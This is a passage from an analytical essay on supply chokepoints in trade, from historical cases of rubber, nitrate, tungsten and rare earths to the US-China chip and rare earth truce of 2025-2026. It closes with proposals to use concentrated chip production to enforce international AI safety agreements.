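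The economic historians Frank and Musacchio show that little happened for twenty years after rubber seeds were taken from Brazil in 1876. Commercial planting in Malaya began only in 1895, and investors became interested when the car industry began to need tyres. Asian growers had planted 15,000 acres by 1901 and 433,000 by 1907. Rubber trees take six to eight years to yield well, so the new plantations matured around 1913, and Asian exports then passed Brazil's. That was 37 years after the seeds left Brazil but only 18 years after commercial planting began.

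Brazil could not respond with plantations of its own. Frank and Musacchio stress its high wages and transport costs, while *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) points to a leaf blight that has ruined every attempt to grow plantation rubber in the Western Hemisphere. Henry Ford's company began trying in 1928 and had lost about $20 million when it sold its Brazilian land in 1945.

#### The British restriction scheme

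British colonies then grew most of the world's rubber. After prices collapsed in 1921, the colonial authorities limited exports by giving each plantation a quota. The scheme had no effect on prices until 1924, when consumption overtook production. Dutch planters in neighbouring colonies had not joined and were willing to sell more. Their competition brought prices down again by 1926, and Britain abandoned the scheme in 1928.

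American buyers started looking for rubber elsewhere. Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia, Ford went to Brazil, and an American company planted guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, in California. Most of these efforts faltered when rubber became cheap again. In 1930 an army major, Dwight Eisenhower, recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule in case of war with Japan, but his report was forgotten as prices fell further. Firestone's Liberian plantation survived, but it never supplied more than about 2 percent of American consumption during the Second World War.

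#### Japan's conquest and synthetic rubber

Japan's armies overran Southeast Asia in early 1942 and cut off 97 percent of the United States' natural rubber supply. The case is a good test of how quickly a rich country can replace an essential material, but it is not evidence about threats, because Japan was not bargaining.

The American rubber stockpile peaked in April 1942 at about 634,000 long tons, roughly ten months' consumption at the 1941 rate. The government built 51 plants for about $700 million to make synthetic rubber. The chemistry was familiar, but nobody had much experience producing butadiene, the main ingredient, in large quantities. The first butadiene plant opened in April 1943. The program relied heavily on an untested process that used petroleum, and its three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. Simpler plants that used alcohol produced three-quarters of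 the butadiene made by June 1944.

The program delivered less than half of the synthetic rubber promised for 1943. Synthetic rubber was plentiful in 1944, but manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, and aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of natural rubber. The stock of natural rubber fell below 94,000 long tons by the end of 1944. Officials expected it to run out in 1946 if American forces had to invade Japan.

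Field argues that the government should have bought more rubber before the war. He estimates that a stockpile large enough to make the synthetic program unnecessary would have cost about $780 million, compared with more than $2.1 billion to build and run the plants. Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, said that buying faster would have pushed up the price and led growers to hold back their stocks in the hope of higher prices. Field answers that growers had a lot of spare capacity and that Jones could have threatened them with competition from synthetic rubber.

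Field's estimate assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound, which is optimistic for an extra purchase of well over a year's consumption. But even at 60 cents a pound, the stockpile would have cost slightly less than the plants.

### Portuguese tungsten

Portugal, a neutral country, used its scarce tungsten to help it stay out of the Second World War. Tungsten hardens steel for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany bought most of its tungsten from China until June 1941, when the German invasion of the Soviet Union closed the rail route. After that, almost all of Germany's tungsten came from Portugal and Spain.

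Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, sold tungsten ore to both sides in the Second World War. British-owned and German-owned mines each supplied their own country, and from 1942 his government controlled how much each country received. Britain and the United States needed the ore less than Germany did and bought much of it to keep it out of German hands. In June 1944, when Germany could do little to punish him, Salazar gave in to Allied pressure and banned all exports of the ore.

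Portugal got what it wanted, but tungsten was only part of the reason. Invading Portugal would have required a German army to cross Spain while most of Germany's forces were fighting in the Soviet Union. Tungsten more plausibly gave Germany a reason to avoid lesser attacks, such as sinking Portuguese ships, as its submarines had done in 1941. Salazar gained by continuing to deliver tungsten, unlike the Confederacy, which gained nothing by halting its cotton deliveries.

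### China's rare earth restrictions of 2010

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels, setting off a dispute, and Japan arrested the boat's captain. It released him on 24 September, within days of the first reports that China had stopped shipping rare earths. China denied that there was an embargo. No factory could have run out so quickly, so if an embargo influenced Japan, it did so through fear of a shortage. China was also applying other pressure at the time, including detaining four Japanese citizens.

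China also tightened its export limits. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues report in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that rare earth prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. The United States brought a case to the World Trade Organization in 2012, and China relaxed the restrictions in 2015 after losing it.

#### How buyers adjusted

In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) treat China's rare earth embargo on Japan as the best case for a sanctioning government, since China dominated the supply and Japan was a major user. They find that Japan adjusted and avoided most of the harm. Gholz's earlier report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, attributes the limited harm to opportunities for new supply, administrative difficulties, and market adjustments during the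 episode.

Gholz and Hughes conclude that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore market structure. This is a reason to treat very large figures with caution, including the Geological Survey researchers' estimate for neodymium. But their argument is about the damage Japan suffered, and a government may concede before it learns how small the damage will be.

Alfaro and colleagues studied how the higher prices affected industries that use rare earths. They worked out how much of each element every American manufacturing industry needs and how hard it is to replace. They compared heavily dependent industries with less dependent ones in the same country, before and after 2010. To measure invention, they used a language model to pick out patents that improved the use of rare earths.

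Patents for using less rare earth, or none, surged outside China, and companies including Toyota, Honda, General Motors, Hitachi and Philips announced work on products that do so. Export growth also rose. In an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, annual export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points more after 2010, which adds up to about 3 percent over eight years. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan, and exposed industries inside China had no similar gain.

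An invented example shows why a shortage can have this effect. Suppose an electric motor costs $1,000 to make and contains $10 of rare earths. A design that needs 30 percent less of them saves $3, which hardly justifies the engineering work. If the price rises twentyfold, the rare earths cost $200 and the same design saves $60. The maker has this incentive because it cannot easily use something else. If it could, it would buy less of the expensive metal and gain little from a more economical design.

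During the cotton shortage caused by the American blockade, mills could use Indian cotton instead. Alfaro and colleagues cite research which found that the blockade spurred better methods for working with Indian cotton. Inventors improved the replacement in that case, whereas after 2010 they found ways to use less of the missing input.

Demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare earth magnets, grew strongly in the same decade and could also explain the export result. But Chinese manufacturers could sell into the same growing markets, and their exposed industries did not pull ahead. The patent evidence is more direct, because the patents are specifically for using rare earths better. In a model fitted to the data, if technology had stood still, China would have gained a lot from its restrictions and other countries would have lost considerably. When companies can innovate,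 China gains modestly and the others lose almost nothing.

#### Why China kept the refining

China still dominates rare earth processing. Alfaro and colleagues write that supply responds slowly because rare earths are by-products, so their output does not simply follow their price, and because processing them is toxic and mines and refineries take years to build.

Buyers' success in using less rare earth probably also helped China. A new refinery needs many years of high prices, and better designs help to bring prices down by reducing demand. When China relaxed its restrictions in 2015, companies that had invested because of the earlier high prices were in trouble. Molycorp, which owned the only American rare earth mine, went bankrupt that year. The Australian producer Lynas survived with the help of loans backed by the Japanese state. Manufacturers had solved their immediate problem by using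 less, and had little reason to pay extra for a second source. Foreign manufacturers were still vulnerable when Beijing restricted exports again in 2025.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Peak share | What the holder wanted | What ended or preserved the position | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederate cotton | About 80% of British supply | British recognition | Britain refused, and the Confederacy lost the war | Failed within 4 years, but American exports had recovered by 1880 |
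| Chilean nitrate | Almost 80% of the world's nitrogen | Tax revenue and higher prices | Synthetic ammonia | About 20 years from the first commercial production |
| Brazilian rubber | Almost 90% of world trade | Export income | Asian plantations grown from Brazilian seeds | 37 years from the seeds, 18 from commercial planting |
| British rubber scheme | Most of world output | Higher prices | Dutch growers sold more | About 2 years after prices rose |
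| Rubber under Japanese control | 97% of American supply | The material itself | Synthetic rubber replaced part of it | About 2 years to reach large volumes |
| Portuguese tungsten | With Spain, nearly all German supply | To stay out of the war | Allied pressure ended exports | 3 years |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | Nearly all world supply | Concessions from Japan | A trade ruling ended the restrictions, but refining stayed in China | Restrictions lasted 5 years, and the dominance continues |

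Most of the market positions lasted for decades, but the attempts to exploit them were much shorter. The Confederate embargo, the British rubber scheme and China's restrictions all ended within about seven years. China and the American cotton growers kept their customers afterwards because nobody had built a cheaper source.

#### How buyers escape

Stockpiles help first because buyers can use them at once. They kept British mills running in 1861 and American tyre factories in 1942. But they only gain time, and a buyer that just waits for the supplier to relent will be as dependent as before when the stock runs out. In 1940 the United States planned a synthetic rubber program, but Jones cancelled it in February 1941, and construction of the butadiene plants had not begun when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

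High prices attract new producers, and the dominant supplier often sets those prices. Britain's quotas made Dutch rubber more profitable, and high Amazonian prices helped pay for the Asian plantations. New producers also need somewhere to produce. Chile's cartels attracted more plants than any other position in the table, but all of those plants were in Chile.

A substitute made by a different method can be a greater danger to an indispensable supplier than a rival selling the same thing. Germany had no nitrate deposits, but it didn't need any once it could make nitrogen compounds from air. Such a substitute may cost more or work less well at first, as synthetic rubber did, so private companies may not pay for it. Governments paid in wartime because they cared more about running out than about the price.

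Leakage, the spread of a supplier's materials or knowledge to its rivals, can speed up any of this. Rubber seeds were an extreme case because a seed needs only soil, labour and the right climate to become a rubber tree. An advanced machine doesn't reproduce itself, and much of the knowledge needed to build and run it is tacit, meaning it exists only in the habits of experienced engineers. America's butadiene plants, for example, were late even though chemists understood the reactions.

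Rivals can also compete more easily when the product stays the same. According to Carrera Galleguillos, the technology of Chile's nitrate plants did not change between 1880 and 1914, so German chemists were competing against a process that was not improving. Scale protected suppliers whose costs were already low, including China's refiners and the Asian rubber planters after 1913, but Brazil's large share did not protect it because its costs were high.

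### Replacing ASML

Chinese engineers are trying to end ASML's monopoly on EUV machines by several of these routes at once. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. TechSpot reported at the time that it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

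The Chinese government aimed to make working chips on its own EUV machine by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The main obstacle was the optics, since China had struggled to match the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML. Recruiting engineers from ASML does not supply the tacit knowledge needed to make these mirrors, because ASML buys them.

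#### The light source of October 2026

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML needed about 250 watts for its first machines in volume production. At 15 watts, printing each wafer would take roughly seventeen times as long, which is too slow for any commercial factory.

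Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that some experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcement of EUV progress may be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. He says China announced an older type of lithography machine some years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

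Political motives don't make the prototype useless, but they are a reason to judge it by its power and reliability. An attempt at replacement can also affect bargaining before it succeeds, because a government that believes a chokepoint will soon disappear may conclude that controls are no longer worth keeping.

#### How long it might take

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide. Thirteen years passed between ASML shipping its first early EUV tools in 2006 and the start of commercial production with its machines in 2019. Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts should start from the late 2030s for large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines, and from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. The same thirteen-year gap after the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 would put commercial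 production in 2038.

Others expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. These forecasts differ less than they seem to, since ASML's own EUV tools were pre-commercial for thirteen years.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows that EUV works and which design succeeded, and because the state will pay. Its rule that chip factories buy at least half their equipment at home also guarantees customers, which the new rare earth mines lacked after 2015. But ASML is the only company that succeeded, while Canon and Nikon gave up, so a forecast based on ASML should also allow for the chance that China fails or takes much longer.

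ASML's supply chain is hard to copy because it has 5,100 suppliers and one EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. ASML is also still improving its product. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes a more advanced generation, called high-NA EUV, that is already going to TSMC and Intel for trials. A Chinese machine that matched ASML's 2019 model would let China make chips it cannot make in volume today, but few foreign chipmakers would want it, so China could stop depending on ASML long before anyone else could.

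#### Older machines

China is further along with DUV immersion machines, which the Dutch and American governments argued about. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, that a Shanghai company had begun producing them, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the plan at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with 130 from ASML. If those 20 machines can reliably make 7-nanometre chips in a working factory, Low and colleagues' date for DUV will look too cautious, but delivery alone would not show this.

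Stockpiling has already reduced what a cutoff could do. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Machines are better to stockpile than chemicals because they keep producing for years, as long as someone can repair them. This is why American officials want ASML to stop servicing the machines it has already sold.

#### A different method

ASML could also lose its position to a different technology, as Chile did. Substrate, an American start-up, has developed an X-ray lithography tool. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* presents it as a potential challenge to ASML. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made working devices with X-rays in 1972, and IBM built chips that way in the 1990s, but ordinary lithography kept improving, so nobody needed the alternative.

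That history is a reason for doubt, though EUV also once seemed unlikely to succeed. An American substitute matters more than a Chinese one to a government seeking influence in Washington. If Substrate succeeded, the Netherlands would lose leverage over the United States even if China's efforts failed.

### The cases nobody remembers

These histories may understate the strength of indispensable positions, because historians write about embargoes, price schemes and wars, while a threat that works need not be carried out and a government that gives in quietly has no reason to publicize it. Much of what is known about the Dutch gains of 2023 comes from interviews with former officials, and few comparable interviews exist for the trade disputes of the 1890s.

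There is also a bias in the other direction. ASML and TSMC look durable partly because they hold such positions now, while most firms that almost reached one have been forgotten.

A fairer test would start with a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Field mentions one from January 1940, when the US Army and Navy Munitions Board named fourteen strategic materials that the country depended on importing. They included rubber, tungsten, tin, quinine, mica, and a fibre for naval mooring cables that came from a small part of one Philippine island. A historian could follow all fourteen and record who supplied them, what those suppliers asked for, and whether buyers found a replacement. Rubber has a large literature, but the suppliers of mica and mooring fibre may have kept their customers for decades without anyone writing about it.

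## When the United States and China each hold something the other needs

In the 2010 rare earth dispute between China and Japan, most of the pressure came from China. When Beijing restricted rare earths again in 2025, its main opponent was the United States, which could in turn cut China off from the chips and machines it badly needed for advanced AI.

Dependence is one-sided when one party could stop a supply and the other has no comparable way to respond. It is mutual when each could impose a loss that the other would make large concessions to avoid. Stopping almost any trade hurts both sides a little, but that isn't enough to make dependence mutual. The Netherlands and the United States need each other's technology to keep producing EUV machines, but Washington could have answered a Dutch cutoff with measures the Dutch could not match, so in practice the dependence was one-sided.

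China's threat works faster than America's. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, as Ford's did. A Chinese data centre cut off from new American chips keeps running on the ones it has, but falls behind over several years. China's threat is therefore better for forcing a quick deal, while America's is better for limiting what China can do later.

The two countries also differ in who controls the supply. China refines its rare earths at home, while American control over chips rests largely on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. Washington needs its allies to cooperate for its threat to work, which helps explain its pressure on the Dutch.

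### From the tariff war to Busan

China began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff war that led to triple-digit levies, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In the same month, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 processor to China. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to lower their tariffs. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the agreement on magnets.

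China still requires exporters of the seven elements to obtain licences, which it grants case by case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chinese officials can therefore speed up or slow down deliveries without announcing a new policy.

The second round began that September, when the United States announced the rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. In October China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with processing equipment, battery technology, some graphite materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time it also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, so a manufacturer in one foreign country might need Beijing's permission to sell to a customer in another. The United States had long claimed similar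 authority over foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed on a truce until 10 November 2026. Beijing paused its October controls for a year and suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. Washington postponed its September rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

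Most of these concessions undid recent escalations. The April licences and the main American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force.

### Three summits and a short extension

The two presidents met again in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The United States still tightened its chip rules during the truce. In June the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes, and a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson urged it to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

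In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two months longer, until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to discuss matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and reached a deal on Chinese imports of American coal in 2027 and 2028. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

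Events then moved quickly.

- On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to match the new deadline, one day before the pause ran out.
- On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies using American AI chips through data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
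- On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).
- On 19 November the Shenzhen meeting ended without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls "strategic stability".
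- On 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January, 17 days beyond the end of the truce.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer explained on television why the two governments had not agreed to a longer truce. According to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026), they had planned two six-month extensions but settled on two months in September because of concerns about compliance. A further extension depended largely on whether the United States received rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". Greer said that Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American licence requests, and he predicted that shipments would rise and both sides would create the conditions for an extension. On 1 December the deadline was still 10 January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the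 G20 summit.

Greer also said that the new chip rule only closed loopholes. He argued that Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate because the controls apply to some 20 to 25 countries, not only China. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' agreement, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The two governments disagree about whether the truce covers new chip controls, so each can think the other is breaking it.

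*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes analysts who say that Trump gained little from the three summits while Xi strengthened his position in the world. Washington spent much of the year asking for faster delivery of materials that American companies could buy without a Chinese licence before April 2025, but it also tightened its chip rules twice without losing the truce. China has used its rare earths to get lower tariffs, a postponed rule and perhaps the return of the H20, but not an end to the controls that matter most to its chipmakers.

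### What happens when the holder acts

Dutch officials never seem to have threatened to withhold ASML's machines, so the talks of 2022 to 2024 don't show what would have happened if they had. China acted twice in 2025, and each time the United States made concessions within weeks.

China could also withstand American retaliation, which the Netherlands probably could not. It earns only a few billion dollars a year from rare earths and magnets, so it loses little by holding them back. It doesn't rely on American troops for its defence, and American law has far less power over a Chinese refinery than over ASML. Beijing endured tariffs of more than 100 percent long enough for Washington to want a deal too.

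Rare earths were only one reason for that deal. The tariffs of April 2025 also threatened to raise prices and empty shelves in American stores, so it is unclear exactly how much of the retreat was due to magnets. The events of October are clearer evidence of the leverage from rare earths. Tariffs had come down by then, Beijing's main new move was the wider set of controls, and Washington postponed a rule it had announced only a month earlier.

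The same events weaken one of Ward-Jackson's objections, that a government can use a chokepoint only once. China used its position in April 2025 and again in October, and more than a year later the American trade representative was still making a longer truce conditional on Chinese deliveries.

China's success doesn't show that a smaller country could do the same. China also had a large economy, its own army and control over many other goods that Americans buy, and any of these may have mattered as much as the rare earths.

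### Two great powers and the countries between them

In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two hegemons, the United States and China, that profit from trading with each other while competing for power over other countries. Each sells an input to the other's industries, as American firms sell chips to Chinese AI companies. Those industries then sell finished technology to the rest of the world. The economists call countries that can use only one hegemon's technology "allies" and those that use both "boundary countries."

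The game has three stages.

1. Each hegemon decides how much to tax or restrict the inputs it sells to its rival.
2. Each hegemon threatens to cut other countries off from its finished technology unless they make payments or change what they buy.
3. Companies produce and trade.

If a boundary country refuses an American demand, its outside option is Chinese technology. Washington can make that option worse by restricting the chips that Chinese companies need. The restriction reduces American chipmakers' profits, so it is worthwhile only if the power the United States gains over boundary countries is worth more than the lost profit. That depends on how far Chinese technology can replace American technology.

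Suppose American and Chinese technology are each worth 50 to a boundary country on their own. If the two do unrelated jobs, having both is worth 100. If they overlap, having both is worth less, say 67. Now suppose Washington restricts chip sales, which makes Chinese technology more expensive and reduces its value on its own to 32. The table shows the consequences, calculated with the model's production function and invented values. The calculation leaves out economies of scale and any Chinese response.

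| | Unrelated, before | Unrelated, after | Overlapping, before | Overlapping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of having both | 100 | 82 | 67 | 56 |
| Value without American technology | 50 | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| American power (the difference) | 50 | 50 | 17 | 24 |
| Value without Chinese technology | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chinese power (the difference) | 50 | 32 | 17 | 6 |
| What the country keeps if both demand the most they can | 0 | 0 | 33 | 26 |

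If the technologies are unrelated, the restriction leaves American power at 50, so Washington gives up chip sales for nothing. It does better to sell the chips and collect the profit, which Clayton and colleagues call accommodation. If the technologies overlap, the restriction raises American power from 17 to 24 and cuts Chinese power from 17 to 6, which gives Washington a reason to contain China.

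#### Why a hegemon presses others to switch

Containment involves both restricting the rival's inputs and getting boundary countries to buy less from it. The second part works through economies of scale. A Chinese industry's unit costs fall as it sells more, so if Washington persuades enough countries to buy less, Chinese technology becomes more expensive for everyone. Every boundary country then has a worse alternative to American technology, and Washington can ask more of it.

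If American firms earn a good margin on the chips they sell to China, Washington may also want other countries to buy more Chinese technology, because each Chinese product containing those chips brings in American profit. In the model, the incentive to contain China outweighs this one when the two technologies are close substitutes and boundary countries gain a lot from the American one.

Boundary countries often benefit from the rivalry. The United States presses them to drop Chinese technology and China presses them to drop American technology, so the demands partly cancel out. Each hegemon also tries to make its own technology attractive, which gives these countries a better alternative when they bargain with the other. The danger for them is that the two hegemons reach an accommodation and stop competing for them.

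American policy on AI looks more like containment than accommodation. The two countries' AI services do much the same jobs, and the deal that required the Emirati company G42 to phase out Huawei hardware is pressure to switch suppliers. The November 2026 rule also reaches into other countries, but its main purpose is to close a gap in the restriction on inputs. It stops Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they cannot buy at home. But it exempts shipments to qualifying American companies' data centres in the five newly covered countries, which gives American cloud providers an advantage there.

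Rare earths fit the basic version of the model less well. China could have used them to handicap American carmakers and motor makers in other countries' markets, but it suspended its export controls in return for changes in American policy towards China itself.

#### Bargaining with threats

Clayton and colleagues sketch an extension that is closer to the truce. The two hegemons bargain before they set any restrictions, and each says what it will do if the talks fail. With equal bargaining skill, they split the gains from a deal evenly, and one side may have to compensate the other:

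payment from China to the United States = (China's loss from a breakdown − American loss from a breakdown) / 2

Suppose the United States would lose 100 from a breakdown and China would lose 80. The United States then pays China 10, perhaps by lowering a tariff. If new refineries cut the American loss to 60, China pays the United States 10 instead. In this extension, threats change the payment but not what anyone produces, and both sides withdraw them once they reach a deal. The paper's example is American threats over semiconductors and Chinese threats over rare earths.

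The extension assumes that each side knows how much a breakdown would hurt the other, so neither needs to carry out a threat. In 2025 both sides carried out threats, probably because neither knew how much pain the other would accept and stopping supplies was a way to find out. If so, the truce, which has lasted a year, may be partly a result of what the two governments learned.

Under the formula, each side also has a reason to build its own alternatives even while a deal holds, because the less it would lose from a breakdown, the better its terms will be next time. Clayton and colleagues make this point about China's chip industry. They also conjecture that a hegemon facing a rising competitor has less reason to promise restraint, because it expects to lose its power anyway, and may start to demand more even from its allies. That would fit the American threat to override Dutch export law.

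### Stable restraint or a pause

The United States and China may have settled into restraint because each has experienced the harm the other can do. Or the truce may be a pause in which both build substitutes for what they need from each other, until one feels safe enough to end it.

There was some evidence of restraint in November 2026, when Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban a week after threatening countermeasures over the chip rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that the extension showed continued goodwill, though analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) saw it as roughly following the timing of the truce. Greer said that China raised the issue of Taiwan in Shenzhen but did not link it to rare earths, which suggests that Beijing is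 limiting what it uses this leverage for.

The truce's shrinking terms, however, suggest that it is fragile. The first term was a year, the planned extensions were six months, and the governments settled on two months. A truce renewed two months at a time gives companies good reason to prepare for its end, although short terms can also make an agreement sturdier, because each side can check the other's behaviour before renewing.

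New factories alone are not enough to tell which reading is right, because each side gains from building substitutes under either one. Better evidence would be whether construction continues when supplies are flowing and prices are low. Foreign investment in rare earths faltered under those conditions after 2015. If that happened again, the United States would stay dependent and keep its reason for restraint.

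#### Stockpiles

If American imports of dysprosium and terbium stayed well above consumption, that would suggest that Washington or its manufacturers were stockpiling in case of a cutoff. China can limit stockpiling because its officials license each shipment and can approve enough to keep factories running but too little to store. Greer's complaint about volume and pace fits this kind of rationing, though slow paperwork would look the same from outside.

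China has already stocked up on DUV machines. If it keeps rushing to buy machines and spare parts while the truce holds, that would suggest Beijing does not expect the truce to last.

#### Refining outside China

A new mine outside China does little for American independence if its ore goes to China for processing. Better indicators are the annual output of separated dysprosium and terbium from refineries outside China, and whether those refineries stay open when Chinese prices fall. Government price guarantees that last beyond the truce would strongly suggest that the refineries' builders are planning for a break.

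China's October 2025 controls covered equipment for processing rare earths. A foreign company building a refinery can buy this equipment from China while the controls are paused, but could lose access if the pause ends. American controls on lithography machines similarly limit what Chinese chip factories can buy. Each government is trying to lengthen the time the other needs to replace what it imports. If both succeeded, they would remain dependent on each other, which might make the truce more stable even though neither intended it.

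#### Chinese chip output

The American threat weakens as China makes more of its own advanced chips. Published estimates of Huawei's output and of Chinese progress on EUV suggest this will be slow. Evidence of faster growth would be Chinese factories delivering more processors and China's new DUV machines running more reliably. Chinese refusals to buy American chips are weaker evidence, because Beijing discourages purchases even while its own chips are scarce.

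Which side ends its dependence first also matters. If the estimates are right, the United States could have enough refineries, stocks and recycled magnets by the early 2030s, while China still lacked EUV machines. Washington would then have much less to fear from a breakdown, and Beijing about as much as now. If Beijing expected this, it would have a reason to use its rare earth leverage before it weakened, even if it preferred today's truce to a fight. It would also have a reason to keep shipments slow, because any extra tonne that Greer obtains can go into an American stockpile.

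## Effects on agreements about AI safety

So far the United States and China have used chips and rare earths to bargain over tariffs and each other's industries. Some researchers want governments to use the same chokepoints to bring about agreements among states or companies to limit, test, verify or slow the development of dangerous AI. Others fear that competition to become indispensable will make such agreements harder to reach.

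### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early account of why chips could help to enforce rules on AI. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data, algorithms and the finished model, but chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Very few companies can make the chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them and work out how much computing they can do.

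A government that knows where the chips are can tell who is able to train the most powerful models and can cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips a developer can link together, and a requirement that several parties approve risky training runs. They disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they warn that whoever controls computing power could use it to entrench their position.

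The small number of producers would make an international agreement practical. If fifty companies in thirty countries made AI chips, a treaty would need nearly all of those countries. But most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's technology, which probably only two or three plants support, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, an annotated article from a draft treaty. Inspectors could count new chips as they left those plants.

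The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Barnett argues that the rules have to apply to training because controlling chips does much less good once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

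In the system Barnett describes, governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip from the factory. People can keep using existing models. He thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding the ones companies have already sold.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI argues that the coalition could work without every country. Members would share supervised computing power with countries that joined, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that stayed out. The outsiders' chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries whose membership would matter most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,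 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that the countries that already control chip exports use that control to discourage unsafe development.

In these plans, supplier states help enforce a deal that other countries make. MIRI's version assumes that the US and China both want a deal. It requires a supply chain with few sites to monitor and governments willing to admit inspectors, but it would work just as well if the Netherlands had no influence over other countries.

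### Asking for something in return

A middle power might also use its position to demand things that the United States or China would rather not give. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, advises middle powers to find a bottleneck that limits what AI can do in the real world, such as lithography or automated factories, and to trade it for access to models, computing power and military protection. He advises trading early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI grows. Chatham House recommends a similar trade. Neither suggests asking for safety testing in return, so the best-known advice on leverage is mostly about getting a larger share of AI.

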